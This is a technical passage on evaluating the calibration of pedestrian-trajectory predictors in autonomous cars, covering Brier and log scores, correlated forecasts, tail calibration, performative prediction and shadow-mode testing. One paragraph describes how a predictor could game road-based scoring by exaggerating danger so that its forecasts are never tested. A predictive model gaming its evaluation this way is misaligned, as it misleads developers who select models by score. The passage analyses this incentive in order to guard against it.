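To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the predictor only ever gives one of four probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 90,000 | 45 | 90 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 95 | 0.0106 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 80 | 0.089 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 55 | 0.55 |
| All | 100,000 | 285 | 320 | 0.0032 |

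In the group that looked safe, pedestrians entered the path twice as often as forecast. Across all groups, the excess was 12%, which an engineer might well tolerate. The two riskiest groups had 15 fewer events than expected, which offset part of the excess of 45 elsewhere.

The error barely affects the Brier score. The score's reliability term averages the squared differences between stated and observed frequencies, and the safe group adds only 0.0000002 to it. The top group adds about ten times as much, although its observed frequency differed from the stated value by only a twelfth of that value. The next table gives each group's contribution in millionths, alongside the matching part of the log score.

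| Stated probability | Brier reliability | Brier reliability, corrected for chance | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 174 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 5 |

The correction in the third column allows for small samples. Even when a forecast of 0.6 is exactly right, the event will rarely happen exactly 60 times in 100, and squaring the difference counts this chance variation as forecast error. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) describes a correction from earlier work that subtracts f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from each squared difference, where f is the observed frequency and n is the size of the group. For the top group, the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the correction is 0.55 × 0.45/99 = 0.0025, so nothing is left. The safe group keeps nearly all of its contribution, and its share of the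 total rises from 6% to about half. The corrected estimate can be negative, as it is for the second group, and some bias can remain. In Siegert's simulation of 100 samples of 250 forecasts, the correction changed the average bias from +0.0032 to −0.0012.

Under the log score, the penalty for the safe group's error is 34 times the penalty for the top group's. An evaluator who looked only at the total Brier score would miss the safe group's error. The predictor's Brier score is 0.00282, against 0.00319 for a constant forecast of the base rate, which gives it a respectable skill of 12%. Correcting the safe group's probability to 0.001 would improve the Brier score by less than one part in 10,000.

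### What the error costs

Suppose slowing down causes a loss of C = 0.8, and a pedestrian who enters the path of a car that has not slowed causes an average loss of L = 1,000. The action threshold is C/L = 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008. The car keeps its speed in the safe group because the stated probability, 0.0005, is below this threshold, but it should have slowed because the observed frequency, 0.001, is above it.

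By keeping its speed for these 90,000 pedestrians, the car loses 90 × 1,000 = 90,000 units. If it had slowed for all of them, it would have lost 90,000 × 0.8 = 72,000 units, assuming that slowing always prevents the 1,000-unit loss. The error therefore loses the car an extra 18,000 units.

The car also slows for the other 10,000 pedestrians, which costs 8,000 and brings its total to 98,000. The total for a car that had no predictor and slowed for everyone would have been 80,000. The relative economic value of these forecasts is −0.23, even though their Brier skill is positive.

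Recalibration alone would not make the predictor useful at this threshold. With 0.001 in place of 0.0005, the car would slow for everyone, as it would without forecasts. The car needs a predictor that can divide the safe group by risk. If 60,000 of these pedestrians had a probability of 0.0002 and the other 30,000 had 0.0026, the car would slow only for the second group. The total loss would be 24,000 units from slowing and 12,000 from the 12 people it missed, half of the 72,000 units lost by slowing for everyone.

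### Ninety events or five pedestrians

If the 90,000 forecasts are independent and the probability of 0.0005 is correct, we should expect 45 events, with a standard error of 6.7. The chance of seeing 90 or more would be less than one in 100 million, so the forecast is too low. It is less clear whether the car should slow, because the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from 0.00080 to 0.00123, and its lower end is practically at the threshold.

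Suppose instead that the 90,000 forecasts came from only 4,500 pedestrians, because the predictor made a new forecast for each of them ten times a second for two seconds. The three-second windows overlap almost entirely, so one pedestrian who steps out can count as 20 events. The 90 events may then come from five people, compared with the 2.25 the forecasts implied. If the forecasts were accurate, five or more people would still step out about 8% of the time, so the evidence against the forecasts, which looked decisive before, is now weak.

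Real forecasts usually fall between these extremes. If each encounter yields m forecasts and the outcomes within an encounter have a correlation of ρ, the forecasts carry about as much information as

(number of forecasts) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 90,000 forecasts are worth about 8,600.

The number of independent forecasts needed to tell a stated probability p₀ from a true probability p₁ is roughly

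n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

This gives a correct predictor a 2.5% chance of failing the test and a wrong one an 80% chance (97.5% one-sided confidence and 80% power).

| Stated probability | True probability | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 19,800 |
| 0.08% | 0.1% | 168,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 810,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 9.9 million |

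A large fleet could collect 9,900 encounters of one kind fairly quickly. Detecting small errors near a threshold, or checking probabilities of one in a million, takes far more encounters. Recording each pedestrian 20 times doesn't reduce the number of pedestrians required by much.

Meteorologists have the same problem, since wet days often follow wet days. According to *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012), they derived the usual confidence intervals for reliability diagrams by assuming that cases were independent. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) compares two simulated forecasting systems that are both reliable by construction. The one that forecasts further ahead has a visibly rougher rank histogram, which an evaluator could mistake for a fault.

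The simplest remedy is to keep one forecast per encounter. An evaluator who wants to use them all can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole encounters, which means drawing them at random, with replacement, and recomputing the result many times. The interval depends on what the evaluator resamples. In Safaei's study of phone videos, the network's advantage over constant velocity at 1.2 seconds had a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.27 when he resampled people, and −0.14 to 0.51 when he resampled the seven video clips. For a fleet, the equivalent of a clip might be a junction or a day.

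*Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) describes a test that needs no groups. The evaluator sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, keeps a running total of outcomes minus stated probabilities, and finds the total's largest distance from zero. In the example, the total goes from 45 to 50, then to 40 and 35. Its standard error over the full set is 15.5, and a reliable predictor's total would get as far as 50 from zero only about 0.2% of the time. This is much weaker evidence than the safe group gives when tested alone, because the riskier groups contribute most of the noise. The test allows for dependence over time, but only if each outcome is known before the next forecast. A three-second forecast meets this condition if it is repeated every three seconds, but not if it is repeated ten times a second.

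### Constant velocity as the reference

A forecast that always gives the base rate is easy to beat. A better reference forecast assumes constant velocity and adds a spread around the predicted path, fitted to earlier drives, so that it can give probabilities other than 0 and 1.

Suppose this reference gives 2,000 of the pedestrians a probability of 0.08 and the other 98,000 a probability of 0.0016, and that 160 people in each group enter the path. Its Brier score is 0.00307, so the predictor scores better, with a skill of 8% against it. But both of the reference's probabilities are above 0.0008, so a car using it would slow for everyone and lose 80,000 units, compared with 98,000 using the predictor.

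The reference forecast needs to be fitted fairly to the test conditions. Safaei refitted his constant-velocity forecasts on other phone clips, using a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve. They then beat the network in its original form by 0.13 in log score at 1.2 seconds and by 0.48 at 4.8 seconds.

### The smallest gap

A pedestrian who stops 20 centimetres from the planned path counts as a non-event, just like one who never leaves the kerb. The evaluator can capture such near misses by also checking the forecast of the smallest gap between person and car over the three seconds, using the tail calibration method of Allen and colleagues. The tail here is the range of small gaps, say below 1 metre.

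Suppose the gap fell below 1 metre in 400 encounters, and the forecast probabilities of this happening add up to 380. The occurrence ratio is 400/380, or about 1.05, which is good. To check severity, the evaluator calculates a z value for each of the 400 cases, as for heavy rain. Here, z rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks, and about 100 cases should fall in each quarter of that range. If 140 fall in the top quarter, the predictor is right about how often people come within 1 metre but underestimates how often they come much closer.

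The method assumes that the gap varies smoothly, but every collision has a gap of exactly zero, so the evaluator should count collisions separately as a yes-or-no event.

### When braking changes the outcome

The comparison with weather forecasting fails once the car acts on its forecast, because the action changes the probability of the event. Suppose the car instead forecasts the probability that the pedestrian will come within 1 metre of it while it is moving. The true probability is 0.002 if the car keeps its speed and 0.0001 if it slows, and the car slows whenever its forecast exceeds 0.0008. No forecast can then be correct. Any forecast above 0.0008 is too high, because the car slows and the true probability becomes 0.0001, and any other forecast is too low, because the car keeps its speed and the true probability is 0.002.

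*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies such forecasts in general and proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each possible action. The pair "0.002 if the car keeps its speed, 0.0001 if it slows" is correct whatever the car then does. This works if the forecast can influence the outcome only through the action. A pedestrian can see the car but not the forecast, so the description of the action has to include everything she might react to, such as how hard the car brakes.

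*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a predictor of this kind, built for questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" *INTERACT* (2026) notes that most predictors still do not take the vehicle's planned actions into account. A model may also receive the action as input without using it. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) tests for this by replacing the vehicle's real action with one from another scene or with the average action, and measuring the effect on the forecast. The model it tests forecasts the labelled contents of future camera images, which change whenever the camera turns, so a large effect would not prove that the model had learned how people react.

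Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) warn in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a conditional predictor trained on recordings can give wrong predictions. Human drivers choose their actions partly by what they see. Suppose half of the pedestrians at a kerb have signalled that they will wait, and these pedestrians step out 0.1% of the time, while the others step out 2% of the time. Drivers keep their speed for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Pedestrians then step out in 0.29% of the recordings in which the driver kept speed, but they would step out 1.05% of the time in front of a car that always kept its speed. The rates differ because a driver's choice to keep speed is evidence that the pedestrian will wait, while the car's choice is not, unless it also depends on the pedestrian's signal. Tang and colleagues therefore want predictors to treat the car's plan as an outside intervention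 rather than another observation.

### Scoring a forecast for each action

The car takes only one action, so only one of the conditional forecasts can be checked against an outcome. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that ordinary proper scores then stop rewarding honesty. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the event has a probability of 0.5 under the first of two actions and 0.25 under the second, and the decision-maker picks whichever action has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the decision-maker picks the first action and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 0.2 for the first action, the decision-maker picks the second, so the 0.2 is never tested and the expected penalty is only 0.19.

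A predictor could benefit in the same way by exaggerating the danger of driving on. The car would stop every time, so the outcome would be easy to forecast and the exaggeration would never be tested. A network cannot influence its own test this way while it trains on fixed recordings, but a developer who then picks the version with the best score on the road might unknowingly pick one that does. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones, prevents this problem in general.

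One remedy is to choose actions partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the car keeps its speed in 1% of cases, each of those cases counts 100 times. With this weighting, the honest forecaster's expected penalty in the two-action example is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, and the false report raises it to 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53. But an operator can't let a car drive on at random when a child is about to step out. Randomising is acceptable only between actions that are both safe, such as easing off a second earlier or later, so we can learn little from it about the dangerous ones.

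Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the part of the penalty that no forecaster could avoid, so that there is nothing to gain from steering towards easy cases. For the Brier score, they group the cases by action, take the squared difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency f, and subtract f(1 − f)/(n − 1), where n is the number of cases in the group. The subtracted term is the same small-sample correction that Siegert describes for weather forecasts. An evaluator can therefore still use reliability tables, with a separate one for each action. Each group needs at least two cases, and in practice many more.

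In the worked example, the car kept its speed for the 90,000 pedestrians in the safe group. Their 90 events are therefore a fair test of the forecast that led to the mistake, which assumed the car would keep its speed. The car slowed for the other 10,000, so their outcomes test only forecasts that assume it slows. If the predictor's 0.6 meant the chance that someone would enter the path of a car that kept its speed, the 55 events cannot be used to check it. The check can find missed dangers, because the car does not react to them, but it cannot show whether the car's precautions were necessary.

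Scoring decisions by their consequences, as in the relative value calculation, is proper here too, but it gives the correct forecast the same score as the many wrong forecasts that lead to the same decision. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score can single out the correct forecast, as long as the addition is too small to change which action is best. Near the threshold, the addition would have to be very small. At a probability of 0.0009, slowing is better than driving on by only 0.1 units, on a scale where a loss is 1,000.

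### Forecasting without steering

An operator can also run a new predictor in a car without letting it affect the driving, which is called shadow mode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places this step after simulation and before a limited release, with the new software logging what it would have done while the existing controller keeps acting. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports running risk-estimation modules this way on live sensor data in a real vehicle.

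In shadow mode, the forecast cannot change the outcome, just as a weather forecast cannot change the weather. Two predictors can also run at the same time on the same pedestrians, so differences between streets or days do not affect the comparison. But the outcomes still depend on how the existing controller drives. If it slows for everyone near a school, the log will contain no data on what happens there when a car does not slow down.

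Live conditions can expose faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. Shadow mode exposed an average of 25 faults per run that isolated tests had not found: 17 in which the agent drifted from its policy and 8 in which it retried unstably. These were faults in behaviour, not errors in probabilities, but a predictor that receives its data late or in a different form could fail similarly.

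### New software, new streets and missing cases

Just as a weather service can run a new model on past weather, a fleet operator can run each new predictor on stored sensor data, so a software update does not have to reset the count to zero. The replay is a fair test only for forecasts of what people would do given the action the recorded car took.

Streets also change, and old recordings don't show those changes. Suppose the operator collects 10,000 independent encounters a month, each with a stated event probability of 0.1%, and raises an alarm if 17 or more events occur in a month, when 10 are expected. If the true probability doubles, the alarm goes off in 78% of months. If it rises by half, the alarm goes off in only about one month in three. With a perfectly calibrated predictor, the alarm would still go off about once every three years.

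The hardest cases to check are those missing from the log. A rain gauge collects rain whether or not anyone forecast it, but a car's record of pedestrians comes from the same sensors and tracking software as its forecasts. If the software never detects a pedestrian, there is no forecast to check. If it loses track of one pedestrian in 1,000, that is 90 people in the safe group, and the log could be missing as many entries into the path as the evaluator counted.

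An operator can estimate how many entries the log is missing by having people review hours of raw video, or by comparing the log with roadside cameras. The hours have to be chosen at random, because reviewing only those with hard braking would leave out the times the car failed to react. If reviewers watch 5% of the footage and find six entries missing from the log, the best estimate for the whole fleet is 120, with a 95% interval from about 44 to 260. Even the lower bound is nearly as large as the 45 extra events that revealed the error in the safe group.
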